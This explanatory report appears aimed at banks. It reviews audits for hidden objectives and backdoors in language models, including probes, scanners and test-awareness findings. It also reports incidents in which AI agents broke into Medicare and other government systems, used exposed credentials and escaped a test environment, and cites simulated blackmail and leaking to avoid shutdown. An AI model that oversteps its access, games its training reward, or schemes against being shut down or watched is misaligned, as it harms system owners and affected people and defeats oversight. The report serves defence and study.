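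Researchers can test such a diagram by changing the activations and rerunning the model. Earlier work had traced how a Claude model chose the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of the same plan in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When they altered the activations to favour "mouse", the rhyme changed about half the time. Even a correct diagram covers only one input, so a bank would learn little from it about the next customer's request.

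### The auditing experiment

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether auditors could discover a secret aim in a model. AI companies often train models using a reward model, a program that scores answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude on documents claiming that reward models have certain flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and hide that it was doing so.

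The resulting model added chocolate to all sorts of recipes, recommended bottled water and had dozens of other odd behaviors. An auditor could find some of these by chatting with it. To win, a team had to identify the aim behind them all, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only question the model and failed to find it.

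The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, so the result doesn't show how much the internal tools helped on their own. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the internal tools that worked in the company's earlier experiments did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data. An auditor might see a feature about flaws in reward models, search the training documents for that subject, and find the aim described there in plain English.

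The experiment strongly supports giving auditors the training data, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a hidden aim from activations alone. A bank that fine-tunes its own model can search the data it used, but it usually doesn't receive the developer's data when it buys a model. An attacker who poisons a model won't share the data he used either.

### Repeating the experiment with AI auditors

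A person who has learned the model's hidden aim can't audit it again, so Anthropic built AI agents to do the audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with internal tools and a search engine for the training data found the aim 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

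If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance of finding the aim, at least one would find it about 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to pick out the right report from the ten. The researchers had also used this model while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

In May 2026 Anthropic tried the harder version, without the training data. It used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to turn activations into a description, and a second learns to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second gets close to the original numbers, since a description that has lost the important information would make this impossible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success as

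share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ total variation in the activations)

and reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining 20% to 40% of the variation didn't survive the trip through words, and nobody knows whether a hidden behaviour would be in the lost part.

With this tool, Anthropic's auditing agents found the aim 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it, even when they had other internal tools. This is progress, because the agents didn't see the data used to plant the aim, but they still failed in about six out of seven attempts. The descriptions also contain made-up details. One included a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. An auditor can check that kind of claim against the text, but can't easily check a made-up claim about the model's calculation.

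Gurnee and colleagues, in July 2026, examined the same model with a cheaper method. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the last layer, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. They could then convert any activations h into a ranked list of words with

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here J is the measured average effect, "norm" rescales the result, W is the model's table for turning its last layer into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

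The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the prompt was a simple sum or a request for banana bread. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. However, the researchers knew the aim, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know it might have overlooked them among ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

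Testing a tool on one model gives only limited evidence of how well it works. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not readily disclose. One model slightly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when it discussed policy. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each attempt.

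The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting alone. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, had the target model continue them as plain text, and gave the results to the agent. The models often continued with material from their training when prompted outside the usual question-and-answer format.

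The table shows how much the agent's success rate changed, on average, when it received one of five internal tools in addition to chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training to conceal it | Change with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 |
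| From example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Internal tools helped most with the easiest models and did some harm with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy results led the agent to follow false leads. One tool was meant to make models more honest by altering their activations, but the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

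Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they made a large difference in one case. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool.

These results favour outside testing, but perhaps less strongly than they seem to. The auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

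Sabotage is much harder to detect when a model has been trained to conceal it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. They identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage, and an attacker who wanted a bank to install his model would train it to do so.

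### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used behaviour that had arisen by itself to test tools for looking inside a model. Their software searched a model's answers for anything unexpected, such as a coding error, and edited the prompt to find the cause. It sampled 30 answers to each version of the prompt so the researchers could measure whether an edit changed the behaviour. In one case, misleading parameter names had caused a coding error.

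The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether particular edits would make a difference. Some versions of this predictor read only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a similar tool. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

The tools usually detected the relevant details, such as the parameter names and the error, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation, and the tools' output almost never indicated that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these behaviours were simple, and that more elaborate ones might leave clearer traces. They still conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. This concession is notable because three of the four researchers work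 at Anthropic, which uses these tools to assess its own models.

A bank can run the other half of this experiment without the model's weights. If its assistant advises against a postponement and cites three missed instalments, an employee can remove them from a copy of the file and ask again thirty times. If the advice stays the same, the missed instalments probably weren't the reason. The bank has to change one fact at a time, and some facts are hard to separate. For example, a customer with no missed instalments may also have a different balance.

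Internal tools have been more useful in showing that models may behave differently in tests. Gurnee and colleagues studied a simulation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 finds information it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in its activations, so the researchers suppressed activity linked to these and similar words. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still did not attempt blackmail in the other 167, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

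Banks often test assistants on invented customers. If an assistant recognises the test, it may behave better than it would with real customers. More realistic tests should help. When Gurnee and colleagues used eleven sets of test prompts rewritten to look more like real use, signs that the model recognised a test fell on all eleven, and significantly so in statistical terms on eight.

### Looking for backdoors

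Probes have done very well on backdoors that researchers planted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in work following the *Sleeper Agents* study, a probe detected with nearly perfect accuracy (an AUC above 0.99) when a model was about to misbehave.

The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build the probe. They could take a general question, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and record the model's activations once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a pattern, and the probe measures how strongly each new request produces that pattern. The probe can't find the trigger in advance, but it can run alongside the model and raise an alarm when a request contains the trigger, so nobody has to search for it among all the possible phrases.

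It is uncertain how far this extends beyond those models. An attacker who knows about the probe could train the backdoor to avoid producing the pattern, and other kinds of model may not produce it. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If the bank set the probe to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, an assistant that handles a million requests a month would produce about a thousand false alarms a month.

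The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 looks for the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor better than the rest of its training data. The scanner feeds the model the markers that normally open a turn in a chat, then cuts the output into fragments. It tries each fragment in a prompt and ranks the fragments by how suspicious their effects are. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much less varied. Parts of the trigger often work too, so the scanner can succeed without recovering it exactly.

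Microsoft's researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies. It may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context. The *SilentCall* backdoor, which any date in 2026 would set off, might be one.

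The method Khilar tested does not require running the model, but it failed on the 16 models whose maker had prepared for it. In eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the weights, but the scanner had no way to identify that point. Future scanners might use that information, though attackers would presumably adapt again.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model that researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary requests, including one for code to validate credit card numbers, and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in its activations as it began to answer. These words were frequent in the altered model and almost absent from an unaltered one. Safety training had made the altered model behave well in ordinary chat, but the words still appeared in its activations, though less often. Banks would have trouble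 using this word list because an assistant that helps a fraud team routinely processes "fake" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the word "fictional" in conversations about novels.

Their method could also help against prompt injection. A tester once gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results. The words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated its activations, but its answer did not mention a problem. A provider could use such a signal to warn the customer. But this was a single example, and no one has published how often the signal would miss an email like the one in EchoLeak.

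### Does data security depend on understanding the model?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares the ideal tool to a brain scan and sets the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His best argument is that outside tests can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, while a model with a hidden aim may carry some internal sign of it on every input. The "reward" and "bias" result is a good example of what he hopes for. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, which adds to the need for such tools.

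The evidence from 2026 falls well short of that goal. Without the training data, the best internal tool found a planted aim in about one attempt in seven, and three internal tools added nothing on natural behaviour. Supporters can fairly argue for funding the research because the field is young and the rate was below 3% before the new tool, but a bank can't rely on future improvement when it decides what to install this year.

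Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers can't show they have found everything that matters, because their tools always leave part of the model's activity unexplained. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of protection. Banks buy virus scanners even though they are imperfect, and an imperfect scanner for AI models could still be useful too. But a bank can rely more on the scanner's alarms than on its clean results, because it can test a flagged phrase by typing it into the model, but has no similar way to confirm that the model is safe when the scanner finds nothing.

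Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a model's behaviour emerges from an enormous number of small interactions, as weather does, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow will leave out too much to be reliable. They would rather study broad patterns across the whole model than take it apart piece by piece. Their criticism fits the modest results of sparse autoencoders in AuditBench, but it applies much less to probes, which detect a broad pattern without explaining the calculation. A bank that wants to know whether an agent is about to upload its credentials may not need that explanation.

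Many security engineers would focus on restricting what an agent can access rather than on studying the model. If an agent can't open the tax files or connect to an outside address, it can't send the files there, whatever is going on inside it. The NCSC's advice on prompt injection takes this approach, and so does FIDES, which can block the result of a malicious instruction without anyone needing to know why the model followed it.

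A useful assistant must have access to something, and it can do harm within its permissions. If a foreign ministry installed the AuditBench model that favours Russia and blocked every outside connection, officials would still receive slightly slanted briefings. Permission checks would not have detected that DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Interpretability might eventually detect problems like these, although researchers can also find both by comparing many outputs.

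The evidence that access limits prevent theft is much stronger than the evidence for checks of the model's internals, so a bank should put the limits in place first. The checks are worth adding if they are inexpensive, as long as the bank doesn't relax the limits when a check finds no problem.

### Who can check a rented model

A bank or agency that rents a model through an API only sends and receives text. It doesn't see the weights or the activations, so someone else would have to run a probe, an autoencoder or Microsoft's scanner.

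The provider is the obvious candidate to inspect a model's internals. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But a provider that audits its own product has a reason to present the results favorably. Karvonen and colleagues also observe that most published case studies don't compare findings from inside the model with what a careful reader would have learned from the conversation. A customer can ask the provider for that comparison, the tool's rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the exact model version tested.

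An outside auditor would have less of a conflict of interest than the provider, and could work on the provider's premises so that the weights never leave. Government bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI already test models and have more technical staff than most banks could hire, but they need the provider's consent, or a law compelling access, to look inside a closed model. The auditor would also need the training data to repeat what the successful teams did in 2025, and providers may guard that data even more closely than the weights.

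The bank would then have to know that the model it rents is the one the auditor examined. Confidential computing could help, because the hardware can sign a fingerprint of the software it runs. If that fingerprint covers the weights, and the auditor publishes the fingerprint of the model it examined, the bank can check that the two match before it sends any data. An update to the model would change the fingerprint, and the audit would no longer apply.

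With an open-weight model, the bank can inspect the model itself or pay a security company to do it. Microsoft's scanner only needs to run the model, not train it further, and Anthropic has released code and trained autoencoders for several open models. A cloud company that hosts open-weight models could scan them for all its customers at once. Microsoft already scans some of the models it hosts for malware, but those scans check the files for malicious code and would not find a backdoor in the weights. If the bank or a supplier has fine-tuned the model, the scan has to cover the fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning could have introduced a backdoor.

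A customer with only API access can still test a model from the outside, and tests of this kind did best in AuditBench. But the three most successful tools had the model continue plain text, write the user's next message or complete an answer that the auditor had begun. A commercial API may allow none of these, so a bank that wants to use these tools should ask for that access before it signs the contract.

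## AI agents that entered government and bank systems

An AI agent can get into files it has no right to read even when no backdoor or attacker's email is steering it. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training entered a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

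### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI gives its models research questions like this one to teach them to find and interpret public information. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The model was experimental, intended for internal use, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI meant it to answer from published statistics, but it had trouble finding them.

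Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then tried Medicare's statistics portal, where researchers look up totals.

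A portal like this normally takes a visitor's choices, such as a year and a type of medicine, and returns a table. The agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public page, without an account or password. The flaw resembles the one in the earlier database example, where a visitor types a command in place of a surname.

Once inside, the agent ran commands, read source code and settings, and retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics. It also wrote files to the server, including a small test file that it read back. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records, deleted data or set up a way to return.

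In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed any credentials, but in a statement published on 28 September it said the agent had retrieved some. Either the reviewers missed them at first, or OpenAI used the word "credentials" more narrowly in the email. A stolen credential may open other systems until its owner replaces it, and the email gave Services Australia no reason to replace any.

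The assurance about medical records is stronger because the portal held totals rather than patients' files, and because a developer can record every command its agent sends and every reply it receives. The Australian government's forensic investigation is a better check, since investigators can examine the server itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence available in September showed no broader compromise of the network.

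Albanese also named three other sites that OpenAI's agents might have used. His deputy, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But a few days later, OpenAI said its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system of Victoria's health department. It said it was unclear how much of the material they queried should have been accessible. OpenAI also said that a crime statistics tool in New South Wales had returned configuration data and operational logs, and that agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. It said its agents had not accessed any individual's medical or crime records at these sites.

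### From the break-in to the parliamentary hearing

The table gives Australian dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists |
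| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other break-ins and found the Medicare case. It told Services Australia 29 days after documenting the case and 83 days after the break-in.

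Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. They emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government sites without authorisation and that it should have responded better.

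The flaw remained unconfirmed for nearly three months after the agent used it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have run commands on the server too. No public account suggests that a criminal found it during those months.

At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, and Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems missed the intrusion. One plausible reason is that the commands came through a public page, so there was no suspicious login to notice.

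### Failed attempts on US and Canadian government sites

Transluce, a non-profit lab in San Francisco that studies AI systems, found signs of two attempted break-ins in North America. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. They were apparently trying to answer a published test question about school counsellors and racial bullying. When the site's defences blocked them, they tried a crude attack on its database, which also failed. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

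The other target was Library and Archives Canada, where an agent was looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that the agent made 899 queries on 28 May and 9 June, 13 of which probed the search system for weaknesses. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* gives the first date as 8 May. Transluce saw similarities with OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempt to them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was no indication that anyone had compromised government systems. *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Nichols, 2026) adds that the agency considers such requests routine and says they do not by themselves show a successful attack.

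In other US cases, agents improperly obtained or used public information. One used login credentials it had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau, and others posted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on an online forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. According to the Associated Press report in Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), access keys were found at the Education Department instead. The SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said they knew of no access to non-public data.

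OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI says models engaged with US govt sites in 'unexpected ways'* reports that Transluce found further activity aimed at federal and state sites, and that it could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. The harm seems to have been slight, but an agent that uses someone else's key to fetch publicly available figures could do the same with a key that gives access to private records.

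### Personal data in India

On 15 October, India's national cyber security agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had entered government and bank systems. Several AI companies had told it that their models reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing on the internet. The agents read business records that included "personal data and confidential material", according to the advisory, which Aryan quotes in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that organisations had left in public code or configuration files, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions.

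The Indian agents apparently did not need to exploit software flaws to reach the data. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* contrasts this with the attack on Hugging Face, where agents did exploit such flaws. It also describes the Indian cases as worse than the Australian one in that agents read personal data. The Indian cases involved several providers, so the problem isn't specific to OpenAI's training.

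CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the victims, so it is not known whether any victim was a bank or a government body. It also did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved, according to Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*.

### People who direct agents to steal

The same advisory, numbered CIAD-2026-0049 according to Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents*, also describes separate attacks that CERT-In found in its own search for threats. Criminals used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations for money. They ran several agents at once and cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. If a victim had only partly fixed the problem, they returned within days and did more damage.

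The hack of South Korean banks mentioned earlier seems to belong with these crimes, since CrowdStrike thinks a person probably directed the AI tools. If so, the agent was following its user's instructions, and the case is weak evidence about whether a bank's own agent would exceed its task.

To prevent such intrusions, an AI company can train its agents to stay within their task, or it can cut off their internet access during tests. Neither measure helps against a thief who picks his own model and runs it on his own computers. But an organisation that removes exposed passwords is harder for both kinds of agent to enter. CERT-In found that both kinds exploited weaknesses that security engineers have known about for years.

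### How the organisations learned of the intrusions

The table covers the agents that exceeded their tasks.

| Organisation | Did agents reach non-public data? | How it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Yes, including internal files and credentials | OpenAI emailed it 83 days later |
| Indian organisations | Yes, including personal data | AI companies reported it after internal reviews |
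| US Department of Education | No evidence of any effect, according to the department | Notice from outside on 25 September, 100 days later |
| SEC and Census Bureau | No, according to the agencies | OpenAI told the agencies |
| Library and Archives Canada | No indication, according to the Canadian cyber centre | Transluce told the government on 28 September |

CERT-In said none of the Indian victims had detected the access. No public account describes any of the American or Canadian agencies noticing the agents before an outsider told them, although their security teams may have seen the traffic and taken it for ordinary probing. Anthropic's models also broke into three companies' systems during tests that Anthropic disclosed in July, and those companies had not noticed either.

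Agents probably exceed their tasks more often than these cases suggest. Most of the cases are known because an AI company searched its own records and chose to report what it found. If the person running an agent keeps no records or does not report what they show, the agent would appear in the table only if it left public traces, as some of the agents that Transluce studied did.

### Whether an organisation's own agent could do the same

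Suppose a bank employee asks an agent for a list of customers in the north who have missed a payment. The reporting system blocks the request because the employee's role covers only the south. In a shared folder, the agent finds an old script containing another department's database password. It uses the password to produce the list and reports that the job is done, and the employee may never learn where the list came from.

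Nobody has reported this exact event at a bank, but agents took each of these steps in the public cases. They continued after a refusal at the Medicare portal, and they used credentials they found in the Victoria and India cases.

Training may encourage agents to take unauthorised routes to an answer. When developers train an agent on research questions, they typically score its answers and adjust its weights to make it more likely to repeat the steps that led to high-scoring answers. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer reached by an unauthorised route scores as high as one reached by a permitted route. Developers can subtract points for unauthorised steps, but only if the scoring software can detect them. This explanation of the Medicare case is plausible but not established.

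Such behaviour seems to be rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had notified just over 100 organisations. But a bank can't use these numbers to estimate the risk from its own agents, because many of the runs may have involved no internet access and the review was unfinished. Commercial models have safeguards that the experimental one lacked, which lowers the risk, but a bank's agent starts inside the network with valid access, so it has much less to get past.

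### Leaks at invented companies

The agents in the Medicare and Indian cases took data while doing a task, and there is no sign that they meant to pass it to a rival or hurt anyone. Anthropic tested for something closer to deliberate betrayal in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to email at invented companies. In some versions the company then planned to replace the model, and in others it changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal.

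In one set of scenarios, the model could send confidential documents to someone who claimed to work for a competitor whose aims were closer to the model's. Models from every developer resorted to harmful acts, such as leaking documents or blackmail, in at least some runs. Instructions forbidding such acts made them less common but did not eliminate them.

The best-known rates come from a blackmail scenario in which the model learned from company email that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, so these rates do not estimate how often an office assistant would disclose a file.

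Critics object that the scenarios were contrived. The model had only a small number of emails, with the revealing ones close together, and few ways to protect its goal without causing harm. A real agent would have access to thousands of irrelevant emails and could ask a colleague for help. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. These results suggest that the model doesn't misbehave because it treats an obviously artificial story as fiction. What a model writes about its situation is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, but the gap is large.

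All these models are now old, and later ones have done better. Part of the improvement may come from newer models recognising that they are being tested. In the blackmail experiment described in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed signs that it recognised the test. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the scenario, which has been public since 2025.

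The Medicare case is better evidence for a bank than any of these simulations because nobody designed it to tempt the agent. Both the agent's question and the refusal it met were ordinary. However, the case supports only the claim that agents may take unauthorised routes to finish a task. The evidence that an agent would betray its employer to a competitor still comes from simulations of invented companies.

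### Removing exposed credentials and excess access

The cheapest measure is to find passwords and keys that anyone can read. This would probably have prevented much of the access in India and the queries in Victoria and at the Census Bureau. Code repositories keep earlier versions of a program, so a password deleted from the current version can still be read in an older one. CERT-In therefore advises organisations to search the history as well and to replace any exposed credential. CERT-In observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations.

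This would not have protected the Medicare portal, which the agent entered without a password. Services Australia needed to repair the software or retire it. The portal was old, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer open-data site.

Least privilege limits what an agent can reach after it gets in. The Medicare portal was separate from Medicare's other systems, which probably did more than anything else to keep the damage small. A bank can likewise let its own agent read only the overdue loans in one region rather than the whole loan database. But staff must then request more access whenever a task changes, and busy administrators tend to grant broad permissions to avoid repeated requests.

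### Giving each agent its own identity

Many organisations find it easiest to let an agent log in with the account of the employee who uses it. The agent then has all her access, and the organisation's records don't show whether she or the agent took an action. If 300 customer files are opened under her name overnight, an investigator will suspect her first.

CERT-In recommends that organisations give each run of an agent a short-lived, limited identity, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. For example, when a bank employee starts a task, the bank's software could issue a token that identifies that run, lists the few systems the agent may use and expires after 30 minutes, so that a thief who copied the token couldn't use it after that.

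The bank can also cancel one run's token without locking out the employee or stopping other agents. But an agent with a separate identity can still use another credential it finds in a shared folder. To prevent that, the database has to check more than the password, for example by accepting each credential only from the machine or program it was issued to.

### Approval, automatic stops and network limits

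Many organisations want a person to approve an agent's consequential actions, such as sending a file to an outsider or making a payment. This safeguard can fail if busy staff approve requests without reading them. The Australian and American cases show that it can also fail because the bank must decide beforehand which actions are consequential. Fetching a web page looks harmless, but the agent sent its commands to the Medicare server through a public web page. No one could have reviewed the 200,000 requests to the Education Department one by one.

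Ordinary software can stop an agent much faster. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that CERT-In advises developers to end a run automatically if the agent enters a third party's system, or finds or uses a credential it is not authorised to have. CERT-In also says a person independent of the run should be able to halt or restart it. US bank supervisors want similar shutdown controls, which the next section covers.

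Such a stop works only if the software detects the event. A password sent to an unfamiliar system is fairly easy to spot, but a refusal is harder to interpret because web pages often fail for harmless reasons. If a bank ended every run after one refusal, it would lose a lot of legitimate work. It could instead allow a few failures on the public web but none on its own loan database, where a refusal nearly always means the agent lacks permission.

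CERT-In also advises developers to enforce an agent's limits through the network instead of relying on instructions to the model. An agent in a test should have only the connections its task requires, and any credentials it receives should be fake. OpenAI has similarly blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and supplied stored copies of web pages, so commands an agent sends to a copy can't affect the real server. This is a strong protection for training, but it is less useful to a bank whose agent has to work with current balances.

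### Keeping logs long enough

OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare intrusion because it had kept records of what its agent did. A bank that uses agents needs similar records of each run, including the request, the systems the agent contacted, the credentials it used and the files it opened. These records themselves contain sensitive data, so the bank has to restrict who can read them.

CERT-In advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. That would have covered the Medicare case, where the notice came after 83 days. But OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. An organisation that learned on 15 October 2026 of an intrusion in November 2025 would have needed logs from about eleven months earlier, and a 180-day archive would have gone back only to 18 April. Keeping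 basic connection records for a year costs more, but it would let a victim use its own evidence to check an AI company's account.

Logs also do little good if nobody examines them. OpenAI had the records of the Medicare intrusion for almost two months before its security team documented it. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. As a recent example, Kwon said at the hearing that OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

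### A duty to notify

Indian organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them. The organisations in the October advisory noticed nothing, so the six-hour period never began. A reporting duty that applies only to victims therefore does not cover these cases, and the AI company must be required to report as well.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they would welcome it. The details, which will determine how much the rule achieves, have not been written, so supporting it now commits the companies to little. If the deadline ran from the day a company fully understood an incident, OpenAI's wait from August to September might have been lawful. A deadline of a few days from the first credible sign would have given Services Australia the chance to close the flaw in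 August, but it would also mean that agencies receive more reports of incidents that turn out to be harmless, such as agents reading public web pages in unusual ways.

The rule also needs to specify who receives the report. OpenAI's email reached the right agency, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not learn of it until nine days later. A single national contact staffed at all hours could have alerted the agency the same night.

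A company can meet such a duty only for incidents it finds, so lawmakers may also have to require it to search its records. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 graphics processors. A small developer could not afford that, though it would have far fewer runs to search.

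## How US bank supervisors examine AI they cannot fully explain

Unlike most users of AI, banks answer to supervisors who can ask to see how they control it. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of this supervision: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). For fifteen years, examiners judged banks' models by guidance written on the assumption that somebody could explain how a model worked. In April 2026 the agencies replaced that guidance and left language models out of the new version. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for language models.

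### What the 2011 guidance asked about a model

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the original guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It dealt with the risk that a bank would lose money because a model was wrong or because staff used it for a job it didn't suit.

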